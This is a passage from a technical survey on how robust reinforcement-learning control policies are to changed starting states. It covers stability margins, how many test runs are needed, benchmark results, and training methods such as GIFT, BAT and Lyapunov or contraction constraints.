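Some papers use the term for tolerated errors in a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Policies in Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2021), Shirani Faradonbeh and Shirani Faradonbeh study an algorithm that estimates a linear plant and computes the optimal policy for the estimate. Their "stability margin" is a bound on the total error in the estimated matrices below which this policy still stabilises the true plant. The margin in *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* consists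 of limits on physical parameters. The running example has a different value for each meaning:

| Work | What the margin limits | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | Constant factor on the action | 2/3 to 2 |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Delay of the observation | Less than one step |
| *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* | Combined gain and phase error | Disk margin of 1.5 |
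| Wafi | Distance to another linear plant | About 0.2 |
| Shirani Faradonbeh and Shirani Faradonbeh | Total error in the estimated plant | 1/3 |
| *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* | Physical parameters of the plant | State multiplier between 0.5 and 2.5 |

The value of 1/3 corresponds to the action having only two-thirds of its estimated effect, and two-thirds is also the lower limit of the gain margin. All six values depend only on the plant and the policy's slope at the goal, so none would change if a larger cubic coefficient moved the edge of the region from 1 to 0.1.

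## Tests and benchmarks that start the policy elsewhere

The most direct way to test how a policy performs from a changed starting state is to run it from that state. This requires a set of perturbed starting states and a way to run the policy from each, but no Lyapunov function or linear model. The tester can record success or failure, the return, or the time until the policy fails.

The runs must also be long enough to classify starts near the edge. In the running example, a state that starts at 1.001 takes nine steps to pass 1.5.

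### Grids, random draws and searches

A *grid* places starts at regular intervals along each state component. If a failing box is wider than the spacing in every component, at least one start will fall inside it. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of components. At ten values per component, two components take 100 runs, and the 18 components of the simulated walker take 10¹⁸. Testers therefore usually vary one or two components and fix the rest, as Nasir and Zenati did with LunarLander.

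*Random sampling* draws each start from a stated distribution and estimates coverage. As with basin stability, the number of state components doesn't affect the estimate's accuracy, but the method rarely finds failures confined to a small region of starting states.

A *search* uses earlier runs, or the policy's derivatives, to choose the next start. Suppose the intended starts in the running example range from −1.001 to 1.001. About 0.1 percent of them fail, so random sampling needs about 1,000 runs on average to find one. A search could run the policy from 0 and from 1.001, then repeatedly halve the interval between the last success and the last failure. It would find a failing start on its second run and locate the edge to within 0.001 after ten more. Halving works here because success turns into failure only once between 0 and 1.001. With the obstacle from 0.6 to 0.7 added, successes and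 failures alternate, and the search might find an edge that isn't the nearest.

Search results don't measure a policy's failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures. A policy that almost always succeeds could still fail from all ten starting states that a search returns.

### How many runs are enough

If a fraction p of starts fail, the chance that n independent random starts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 100 this is 0.905, so 100 runs miss the failures about 90 percent of the time. To turn a test without failures into a limit on p with 95 percent confidence, set the chance to 0.05 and solve for n:

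n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| True failure rate | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Runs without a failure needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

If one of 3,000 runs fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.16 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent if none fail.

Most benchmarks use far fewer runs per condition. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues run each trained policy for 20 episodes under each change. Even if all 20 episodes succeeded, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Chen and colleagues also train five policies per method, but pooling their 100 episodes would limit only the average failure rate across the five policies. All the policies use the same evaluation seed, so the 100 episodes would presumably cover only 20 different starts.

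Hardware tests use even fewer trials. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 successes in 30 trials on a real two-armed robot. The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run success rate is about 42 to 75 percent. The result is ample evidence of progress over the untrained model, which never succeeded, but 30 trials are too few to identify rare starting states from which the policy fails.

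### Early tests on pendulums and walkers

The 2012 pendulum study mentioned earlier, *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies*, compared look-ahead tree policies with a neural network and a sum of *radial basis functions*, which are smooth bumps centred on particular states. A *look-ahead tree* policy simulates several sequences of actions before each decision and takes the first action of the best one. Training adjusts which branches it explores. Training used a single starting state, with the pendulum at an angle of −π.

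The score was *regret*, the return of an optimal policy from the same start minus the return of the tested policy. The tree policy had almost no regret over large parts of the pendulum's range, whereas the radial-basis policy, like the network, could have high regret after a small change in the starting state. The tree policy had more regret around an angle of π. That is physically the same position as the training start, so the policy was probably sensitive to the number that encodes the angle rather than to the position. The comparison favours the tree policy in that it has an exact model of the pendulum at every decision, so it can plan afresh from an unfamiliar state.

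In a second task, the tree policy chose drug doses for a simulated HIV patient. The study multiplied each of the six starting variables in turn by factors from 0.1 to 10. The return stayed above 3 billion, while the best network and radial-basis policies earned about 1 billion from the unchanged start. Changing one variable at a time can't reveal failures that occur only when two change together. The return also rose when the patient started with more healthy cells, which presumably makes the problem easier. Measuring regret against an optimal policy would have corrected for that, but the study could compute an optimal policy only for the pendulum.

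For a walker, the time until a fall is often more informative than the return. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, compute it without simulating thousands of long walks. They trained two PPO policies for a simulated two-legged walker, one with random pushes during training and one without, and analysed each as follows:

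1. Begin a list of states with one state in which the left foot has just landed, plus a single entry that represents every fall.
2. From each listed state, simulate one gait cycle (two footsteps) under each push in a chosen set, including no push.
3. If the next landing state is more than 0.6 from every listed state, add it to the list. Otherwise, replace it with the nearest listed state.
4. When the list stops growing, assign a probability to each push and calculate the expected number of cycles before a fall.

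If Tᵢⱼ is the probability that state j follows state i, the expected time from state i is

mᵢ = 1 + Σ Tᵢⱼ mⱼ, summed over all j except the fall

Talele and Byl applied pushes of 1,000 newtons, each lasting 0.008 seconds, in 60 percent of cycles. The policy trained without pushes lasted about 32 cycles on average, and the one trained with them about 10,467. With an average of 32, about half of the walks would end within 22 cycles. When it wasn't pushed, the first policy had a chaotic gait but apparently never fell. A positive Lyapunov exponent indicates chaos, but it can't rule out a gait like this one that never leads to a fall.

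The perturbations are pushes, and pushing a time-invariant system amounts to starting it from a new state. The calculation therefore gives an expected survival time for every listed state, and it identifies states from which the walker has a more than 99 percent chance of falling in the next cycle.

In their calculation, the walker using the policy trained with pushes never fell when the 600-newton pushes were all forward or all backward, but it fell about once in 32,260 cycles when both kinds could occur. This is their most useful result for test design, because a benchmark that applied each kind separately would have given the policy a perfect score. The calculation merges nearby states, so "never" is approximate, but the effect is plausible, since one push can leave the walker in a state from which it can't survive another.

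### Random starts against searched ones

Wang and Liu compared random starts with starts found by search in Overcooked, the cooking game described earlier. They allowed up to three changes to the kitchen before play, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Every altered kitchen had to be possible in ordinary play.

The search begins with recorded games from the usual start. For each possible placement, it uses the policy's derivatives to estimate how much that placement would lower the probability of the policy's original actions. It then combines the placements with the largest estimated effects, leaving out those common in normal play. The search takes little compute because it doesn't play new games to check its estimates, but it may not find the worst start.

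They tested five agents per method on each layout, from 40 random and 10 searched starts, with 100 games per start. These are the average scores on four of the six layouts for agents that trained in *self-play*, where one policy controls both cooks:

| Layout | Usual start | Random starts | Searched starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 |
| Cross | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
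| Double Counters | 304.7 | 29.8 | 9.3 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 46.9 | 10.8 |

Across all six layouts, random placements alone removed between 74 and 96 percent of the score, so a tester would have found this weakness without any search. The search mattered more for more robust agents. Agents trained with a varied group of partners scored 365.6 on Coordination Ring from the usual start and 234.7 from random starts, which looks fairly robust, but only 121.3 from starts found by the search.

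In one case, searching for bad starts worked no better than choosing starts at random. Agents trained with RADIAL, a method that protects against small errors in observations, scored 51.1 on Cross from searched starts and 47.9 from random ones, a difference within the reported errors. The score from searched starts is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case score, and a better search could find a lower one.

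Wang and Liu also tested each agent from starts that the search had found for the other four. These starts did less damage than the agent's own but consistently more than random ones. Different agents therefore share some weak points, so it is worth publishing difficult starts for testing policies whose internals aren't available. But all five agents had the same training method and network design, so the result may not carry over to very different policies.

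Wang and Liu also found that random placements were more harmful when they excluded the ones the agents had often seen during play. This supports their explanation that the agents fail because the kitchen looks unfamiliar, rather than because a stray onion gets in the way.

### The starting state in recent benchmarks

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus repeats them with seven kinds of change: camera, lighting, background, sensor noise, instruction wording, object layout and the robot's initial state. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model on LIBERO alone. The model succeeded in 74.4 percent of episodes on LIBERO, and its success rate was 12.2 points lower on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. The rate fell most when the robot's initial state changed, dropping 36.5 points to about 38 percent.

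If the seven kinds of change count equally, the other six lower the score by only about 8 points each. The model is therefore quite robust to most changes and fragile to one, but the average makes it look moderately robust to all of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because 10,030 episodes allow roughly 1,400 for each kind.

π₀.₅, a competing policy trained on demonstrations, lost 11.2 points on LIBERO-Plus, almost the same as the model trained with reinforcement learning. A second benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, includes tests that swap the positions of the objects before the episode. In these tests, the success rate of π₀.₅ fell from 96.9 to 20.8 percent, while the other model's fell only from 74.4 to 57.5. The model trained with reinforcement learning is thus much more robust to swapped objects than to a displaced arm. Both are changes to the starting state, so a benchmark that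 grouped them together would hide this difference.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated robot hands that play the piano. At the highest of three levels, the benchmark starts each episode with each hand displaced by up to 50 millimetres along one axis and 20 along another. The two lower levels use smaller displacements. For PPO, displaced hands and disturbed actions reduced the reward most, while changes in gravity and friction were generally less harmful. The results are curves from evaluations during training, so they seem to show how well PPO learns when the hands start out of place. A policy trained without these displacements could do worse when tested with them.

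RobustRLlib is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 273 test configurations, but none of its main test grids displaces the robot's starting state. The nearest equivalents are a 60-newton push on a one-legged hopper every 250 steps, small random changes to the hopper's state at every step, and a goal that moves by 0.25 metres. The software can relocate a named body, so adding a test that displaces the starting state looks feasible.

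A policy that scores well on RobustRLlib may still be sensitive to its starting state, and the published results give little basis for predicting whether it is. Chen and colleagues found that robust training methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the strongest. They also found that methods didn't reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed for.

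### Choosing the size of the change

The size of the displacement a benchmark's designer chooses can determine the result. In the running example, the policy scores 100 percent if the benchmark starts it 0.9 from the goal and 0 percent if it starts it 1.1 away. A reader can't tell from either score that the margin is 1.

The size of the changes tested also affects which kind appears most harmful. In OmniPiano, the largest hand displacement is more than twice the width of a white piano key, while the largest standard change in gravity is about 15 percent. Hand position might rank lower if the largest displacement were 5 millimetres. For random displacements, the stated size is the standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution but the half-width of a uniform one, so at the same level the Gaussian version spreads the hands about 1.7 times as widely.

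The size of a change in the input doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt performance. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-based robot policy on altered images. Blurring changed the images by 13 percent and cut performance to a third, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect.

Testing several displacement sizes and reporting the success rate at each is more informative than testing one. The sizes need to be close together, because the walker that Young and Pugeault tested lost much of its reward at some displacements but recovered at larger ones.

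### Starts that no policy could handle

A policy can score low because no policy could succeed from some of the starting states tested. In the running example, if the actuator can't push harder than 1, the best coverage any policy could achieve for starts between −1.2 and 1.2 is 83 percent.

Regret distinguishes starts where no policy could do well from starts where the tested policy does poorly, but it requires an optimal policy, which is rarely available for a large task. A substitute is to run several policies from the same starts. If any of them succeeds from a given start, the task can be solved from there, but it may also be solvable when they all fail, since the policies may share a weakness.

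Wang and Liu's results allow a rough check of this kind. On Cross, the self-play agents in the table scored 36.1 from random starts. Agents first trained with varied partners and then retrained on altered kitchens scored 333.8 on the same test, so most of the original loss was avoidable. Requiring altered kitchens to be reachable in normal play helps rule out hopeless starts, although a reachable state can still be hopeless, as when a robot is already falling.

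A task score can also omit safety violations. In RobustRLlib's drawer-opening task, a PPO policy trained under randomised physics succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes but exceeded its joint-strain budget in every episode. Another method succeeded just as often and stayed within the budget in 84 percent of episodes. A test from perturbed starts should therefore record safety violations as well as success.

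### Spread between runs

Two policies with the same average return can differ greatly in how much their returns vary from start to start. *Beyond Expected Return*, by Flageat, Lim and Cully, gives the example of two robots with the same average return, one that cooks a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, and one that cooks a decent breakfast every day.

They measure spread by the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). To calculate it, take the median return over all runs, find how far each run's return lies from that median, and take the median of these distances. Their text sometimes calls this the "mean absolute deviation", which is a different quantity. They then combine spread with the average return in a *lower confidence bound* (LCB):

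LCB = average return − α · MAD

The user chooses α. With α = 0 the bound equals the average return, and larger values penalise spread more heavily. Despite its name, the bound doesn't give a confidence level, so it can't replace the limits on failure rates above.

Flageat and colleagues tested several algorithms on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, running each policy 256 times. SAC and TD3 are the algorithms introduced earlier. *Evolution strategies* (ES) tries out random variations of the policy's parameters and moves towards those that earn more, and R-ES also penalises spread during training. With random variation in the starting state, the results were:

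| Algorithm | Average return | MAD | LCB with α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |

SAC has the highest average return but falls behind both versions of ES when the bound penalises spread with a very large α. SAC's MAD is only about 0.02 percent of its return, and ES overtakes it only when α exceeds roughly 1,400. Few users would give up more than a quarter of the return to remove so little variation. The spread was larger on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, where SAC had a MAD of about 151 and an average return of 5,656.

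The MAD has a more serious weakness for finding bad starts. Flageat and colleagues chose it because a few unusual runs hardly affect it, but those runs may be the failures. Suppose that every superb breakfast earns the same return and so does every burnt one. The median return is then that of a superb breakfast, and 85 percent of runs match it, so the MAD is 0. The robot that always cooks a decent breakfast also has a MAD of 0 and the same average return, so the two robots have the same LCB for any α. The *interquartile range*, their suggested alternative, is also 0 because it leaves out the lowest quarter of the runs.

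The standard deviation would show the difference, since for the first robot it is 36 percent of the gap between a superb breakfast and a burnt one. For starting states, it is simpler to report the number of failures and the lowest returns, along with the starts that produced them. Other testers can then rerun those starts and search nearby for worse ones.

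## Training policies to tolerate changed starts

When tests find starts from which a policy fails, its developers can train it further. Some methods try to slow the growth of small perturbations, while others try to make more starts succeed, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Changing the policy in the running example to u = −1.9s + 2s³ lowers the slope of the closed loop at the goal from 0.5 to 0.1, so small gaps there close much faster, but it also shrinks the region of attraction, moving its edge from 1 to 0.67.

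### Rewards that leave part of the state free

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault attribute much of the sensitivity of trained policies to the reward, because training does not encourage a policy to control the parts of the state that the reward leaves out. Suppose the running example had a second component, v, that also doubled at every step unless the policy acted on it, and that the reward depended only on s. A policy that ignored v would lose no reward, but its maximal exponent would be at least ln 2 however well it controlled s.

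This explanation fits the simulated humanoid, whose walking reward ignores its arms, and the negative exponents of SAC and TD3 on tasks that reward holding a fixed position. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on those tasks with the same rewards.

### Penalising the spread of simulated futures

Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on runs simulated with that model. In their 2024 study, Young and Pugeault added a penalty that is meant to lower the maximal exponent:

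1. From one state, simulate three futures of 15 steps each. They differ because both the model and the policy make random choices.
2. At each step, compute the variance among the three predicted states and among the three copies of the model's internal memory.
3. Add up these variances over the 15 steps and add the total to the loss that the policy minimises.

The penalty works because an unstable closed loop amplifies random differences. Suppose noise with variance σ² enters the running example at every step. Near the goal, where the slope is 0.5, the variance of the state levels off at about 1.33σ². With a slope of 2, as at s = 1, it would reach about 360 million σ² after 15 steps if nothing limited it. However, a policy can also reduce the penalty by acting less randomly or by staying in states that the model predicts with low uncertainty, and neither necessarily lowers the exponent.

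The results are averages over three training runs per task:

| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
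| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks and rose on the cart-pole swing-up. It became negative only for the point mass. On the standing task, a small gap now takes about 35 steps to grow tenfold instead of 14. On the walking task it takes 16 instead of 14, which would hardly matter in an episode of 1,000 steps. The cheetah's reward fell by about 8 percent. Young and Pugeault do not report how much these figures vary between training runs, so some of the smaller changes may be chance.

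The tests added fresh Gaussian noise to every observation throughout each episode, and did not measure whether the penalised policies tolerate changed starts. These policies earned more than the originals on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two.

These gains don't match the changes in the exponent. The exponent fell most on the standing task, where reward under noise didn't clearly improve, and it rose on the swing-up, where reward did improve. The penalty may have helped for some other reason, such as making the policy act more smoothly. The penalty seems to lower local growth on some tasks, but nothing shows that it enlarges the set of successful starts. It also adds some computation, which Young and Pugeault limited by using only three futures, and it depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

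### Retraining towards the best run

GIFT (Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning) doesn't need a learned model. It takes a policy that already does its task and replaces the reward:

1. Run the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starts.
2. Keep the sequence of observations from the run with the highest total reward. This is the *reference trajectory*.
3. At each step of further training, find the reference point nearest to the current observation. The point that follows it in the reference is the target.
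4. Reward the policy according to the distance d between its next observation and the target, and ignore the original reward.

The new reward is

r = 1 / ((κd)² + 1)

With the published value κ ≈ 2.38, the reward is 1 at the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The reward depends on every component of the observation, so the humanoid is now also rewarded for controlling its arms.

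| Task | SAC exponent, before and after | SAC reward, before and after | PPO exponent, before and after | PPO reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.066, 0.0047 | 975.7, 974.4 | 0.046, 0.053 | 960.5, 903.8 |
| Walker, run | 0.084, 0.0106 | 758.8, 735.1 | 0.107, 0.064 | 656.2, 634.9 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.065, 0.0057 | 937.1, 961.7 | 0.012, 0.0036 | 83.5, 13.3 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.192, 0.0034 | 919.6, 939.7 | 0.012, 0.0048 | 27.6, 3.7 |
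| Humanoid, run | 0.206, 0.0040 | 282.1, 345.5 | 0.010, 0.0064 | 11.8, 7.6 |

For SAC, this result is much stronger than that of the 2024 penalty. The exponents fell by factors of about 8 to 56, while the rewards stayed roughly the same or rose. On the humanoid's walking task, a small difference in state takes about 680 steps to grow tenfold, instead of 12.

Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO as well, but the largest in their figures is about threefold, on the humanoid's standing task. On the walker's walking task the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, though the confidence intervals overlap widely, so there may have been no real change. PPO's rewards on the humanoid tasks were already very low and fell further. GIFT can only copy the best run it finds, and a policy that hardly does the task probably has no good run to copy.

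Every exponent stayed positive after GIFT, but for SAC this may no longer indicate chaos. The target depends on the nearest reference point, not on the time, so a walker that falls half a stride behind can still earn the full reward. A constant delay contributes an exponent of zero, so even a policy that followed the reference perfectly might not have a negative exponent. Values near 0.004 are also small enough to come from slow drift over 1,000 steps.

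The evidence that GIFT helps a policy succeed from more starts is weaker. After retraining, the SAC humanoid that had fallen over while walking stayed upright from the same start, and average rewards over 100 starts rose on all three humanoid tasks. But Young and Pugeault don't count successes or measure a region of attraction, and they warn that convergence may be poor from starts far from those used to choose the reference. The tests therefore don't fully support the word "global" in the method's name. GIFT also needs a second round of training, apparently as long as the first, and it limits the policy to one way of doing the task.

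### Training from more starts

A more direct approach is to begin training episodes from a wider range of states. In the running example, a policy that started beyond 1 would receive a penalty for pushing too weakly there. If training reduced the cubic coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1, the edge would move from 1 to about 2.24. The exponent at the goal would still be ln 0.5, so measuring it would not reveal the improvement.

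Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested this on simulated robots trained with TD3. By default, each episode starts with every joint within 0.1 radians of its standard angle. They instead drew each joint angle from a fraction κ of the joint's full range, and compared policies trained on these wider starts with policies trained on a narrow range. These are the average returns from the wider starts, over ten training runs:

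| Robot | κ | Trained on narrow starts | Trained on the same wide starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker | 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker | 1 | 10 | 585 |
| Ant | 1 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

Training from a wide range of starting states helped the walker greatly but made no difference to HalfCheetah. Reda and colleagues explain that HalfCheetah is naturally stable once it has dropped to the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. Ant is stable in the same way but still gained a lot, so stability can't fully predict which environments benefit.

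Wider starts also slowed learning and lowered the final return on most of the robots. The walker's return was 2,459 when it trained and tested on narrow starts, compared with 1,793 at κ = 0.5. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a walker that starts in a tangle has to recover before it can walk. Reda and colleagues don't report how the policies trained on wide starts perform from the usual start, so it is unclear how much performance they lost there.

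Varied starts can disrupt training less if they are introduced later. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) found that random starts severely hindered a simulated robot hand when used from the first iteration of training, but made the controllers much more robust to changed starts when introduced at the tenth iteration or later. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gradually widened the range of starts while teaching a pretrained robot policy a new task from as little as one demonstration. The policy then coped with a wider range of object arrangements without further demonstrations, although arrangements that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

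Training from diverse starts can also help a policy withstand pushes in the middle of an episode, as expected if a push amounts to a new start. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), policies trained this way coped best with pushes on simulated swimming, walking and hopping robots. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) scaled up the starting states at test time and found that policies did better when training had used more random seeds, and so more different starts.

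Designers may still choose the wrong starts. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes policies that take over when a robot gets into trouble. Training used heavily randomised starts and took 3 to 10 million steps, depending on the robot. The starts left out some states the robot could reach, such as lying face down, so success from those starts could overstate how well the policy recovers in use.

### Training on starts found by search

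One way to choose better training starts is to search for those that do the most damage. Wang and Liu tried this as a defence for their Overcooked agents. An agent may earn nothing at all from such a start, and reinforcement learning then has no success to build on. Their method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore has two stages:

1. Record ordinary games and add the misplaced objects to the recorded observations. Using supervised learning, train the agent to act roughly as it did without those objects.
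2. Continue with reinforcement learning from a mixture of the usual start, five searched starts and five random ones.

The second stage took 8 million steps, compared with 10 million for the original training. As a control, Wang and Liu gave other agents extra training from the usual start only. They also trained agents from the same mixture of starts as BAT but without the supervised stage. These are the self-play agents' average scores from searched starts:

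| Layout | Extra training only | Varied starts | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 36.8 | 221.1 | 197.2 |
| Cross | 5.0 | 90.8 | 196.3 |
| Double Rings | 39.4 | 153.7 | 138.0 |
| Double Counters | 9.3 | 88.4 | 98.5 |
| Matrix | 10.8 | 106.1 | 107.6 |
| Clear Division | 4.9 | 114.1 | 247.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied starts. The supervised stage clearly helped on Cross and Clear Division, but elsewhere it made little difference or gave slightly worse results. BAT's advantage was more consistent from the usual start, where it outscored both alternatives on all six layouts. Training from varied starts alone lowered the score from the usual start by up to 9 percent.

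BAT made the agents much more tolerant of changed starts, but searched starts still removed between 47 and 72 percent of their score, compared with 88 to 99 percent for the control agents. Wang and Liu didn't measure whether nearby runs separate more slowly after BAT.

### Disturbing the actions or observations

Other methods disturb the policy throughout training instead of changing where it starts. Venkataraman and Seiler varied the gain during training by random factors between 1 − b and 1 + b, and raised b from 0 to 0.4. A designer can use b to choose how much performance to trade for a wider disk margin.

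Their closed loops were linear, so every stable policy already converged from every start, and the method could improve only the feedback margin. In a nonlinear system, it might also widen the range of starts from which the policy converges. The policy in the running example fails from 0.9 if the gain is 0.8, so training with random gains from starts near 0.9 would penalise the weak push that causes the failure. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on trained policies.

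*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trains policies against false observations. It estimates the worst-case return from runs that ordinary training has already collected, and reports the highest worst-case returns on its benchmarks. Wang and Liu's experiments suggest that protection against false observations only partly carries over to changed starts. RADIAL, which protects against small observation errors, improved scores from searched starts on five of the six layouts, but by less than training from varied starts did. It also lowered the score from the usual start by 20 to 45 percent.

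### Lyapunov conditions in the objective

Training can also encourage a Lyapunov function to decrease, instead of leaving this to a check on the finished policy. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network, L, alongside the policy and add this term to the policy's loss:

β · max(0, ΔL/Δt + μ)

Here ΔL is the change in L over a step of length Δt, μ is the slowest acceptable rate of decrease, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If L falls fast enough, the penalty is zero and the policy is trained on reward alone. L has its own loss, which penalises negative values, too slow a decrease and nonzero values at the goal. Without μ, a function that was zero everywhere would make this loss zero without proving that the policy is stable.

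The condition that L fall by at least μΔt at every step can't hold all the way to the goal. In the running example, the state halves at every step near 0 but never reaches it, so L would have to fall by at least that amount infinitely many times from a finite value. Gill and Constantiescu therefore drop μ when they use L as a certificate.

On the pendulum, SAC with this term learned faster than four other methods and settled closest to upright. Its L also broke the decrease condition least often along simulated runs. This doesn't show that SAC with the term has the largest region of attraction, because Gill and Constantiescu checked each method with a different L, and a certificate has to cover a whole level set, including states between the sampled runs. On a simulated quadrotor, PPO with the term followed a path more accurately than plain PPO, but the comparison shows only one starting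 position. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that they tuned β and μ by hand and have no stability guarantee for the algorithms.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, make the decrease itself the objective. Let c(s) be the squared distance from the goal, capped at a maximum c̄, and let L be at most α₂c. Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, records M runs of T steps and tries to make the average of

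L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s)

at most −ε, where α₃ and ε are positive constants. According to their theorem, if the runs are long enough for the chosen ε, then the expected squared distance from the goal shrinks to zero with a probability that approaches 1 as M grows.

However, the theorem's conditions appear to contradict each other. The changes in L along a run add up to its last value minus its first. L always lies between 0 and α₂c̄, so the average decrease per step, and therefore ε, can be at most α₂c̄/T. But the required run length means ε must be greater than (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T. No set of recorded runs can satisfy both bounds, so the theorem as published doesn't certify any policy.

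In an experiment separate from the theorem, L-REINFORCE brought a cart and pole to rest from several starts, whereas standard REINFORCE left the cart away from its target and the pole oscillating. This is modest evidence that the objective helps a policy succeed from more starts. Han and colleagues did not measure an exponent or a region of attraction. Each update used 20 new runs of 250 steps.

### Making nearby runs converge

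A closed loop is *contracting* in a region if nearby runs there keep moving closer together, under a suitable measure of distance. In the running example, with ordinary distance, this requires the slope of the policy to be between −3 and −1. The original policy meets this condition only for |s| below 0.577. If a policy met it everywhere and also kept the state at 0 once it got there, every run would converge to 0. In this example, the constraint would therefore both limit local growth and widen the region of attraction.

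Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, applied a constraint of this kind to PPO on a task of pressing a simulated peg against surfaces of varying stiffness. Plain PPO learned some unstable behaviour even though the reward penalised errors in both position and force. In tests of 8,000 runs, the share that ended with large errors, mostly from oscillation or drift, grew during training to just under 0.5 percent, but this barely showed in the average return. With the constraint, no runs ended with large errors, and the average return was slightly better. Zero failures in 8,000 runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.04 percent. The runs also differed in surface and target, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting state.

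The constraint requires a model of the dynamics, but it still worked when Song and colleagues changed the real parameters by up to 50 percent, and the stiffness by up to 100 percent. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) learns the model from data and gives a statistical bound on the tracking error that accounts for errors in the model. Contraction may also be possible for only some of the starts. If the actuator in the running example can't push harder than 1, no policy can make runs contract beyond s = 1, because doubling then adds more to the state than the actuator can remove.

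Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produces contraction without an extra term. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) compared robot policies that imitate demonstrations with the same policies after further reinforcement learning. After the extra training, runs from nearby states converged more strongly, and performance fell more gradually under small disturbances. The paper does not claim that performance improves from starts unlike those in the demonstrations.

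## Where the metrics disagree

A training method can lower a policy's Lyapunov exponent, widen its region of attraction or raise its return from difficult starts, and can do any one of these without the others. So which policy looks best depends on the metric. The table compares the metrics described so far.

| Metric | What changes | Size of change | Average or worst case | Horizon matters? | Units matter? | Assurance | Cost |
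|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal Lyapunov exponent | Start | Infinitesimal | Average over time | Only in estimates | Only in estimates | Estimate | Long runs from a few dozen starts |
| Finite-time exponent | Start | Infinitesimal | Worst direction at each start | Yes | Yes | Estimate | One short run per grid point |
| Separation bound | Start | Any pair of starts in a region | Worst case | Yes | Yes | Proof only if growth has a proven limit | A grid over the region |
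| Steepness of the return | Start | Small | Worst case | Yes, also through the discount | Yes, except the Hölder exponent | Upper bound | Low once the growth rate is known |
| Spread of returns | Start | Set by a distribution | Typical run | Yes | Units of reward | Estimate | Hundreds of runs |
| Coverage | Start | Set by a distribution | Average | Runs must be long enough | No | Statistical | About 3/p runs to rule out a failure rate p |
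| Starting-state margin | Start | Any | Worst case | Runs must be long enough | Yes | Upper limit from a search, lower limit from a certificate | That of the search or certificate |
| Certified region | Start | Any | Worst case | No | No | Proof, statistical bound or search | Minutes to hours, far more for formal proofs in many dimensions |
| Reachability margin | Position of the failure boundary | Any | Worst moment of a run | Yes | Yes | Exact for the simulated run | One run |
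| MBR | Start beside an obstacle | One grid cell | Average | Yes | Yes | Estimate | One run per grid state |
| ASAS and TASAS | Start | Set by a distribution | Sum over traps | Yes | Cell size matters | Estimate | Many runs, plus restarts from each trap for TASAS |
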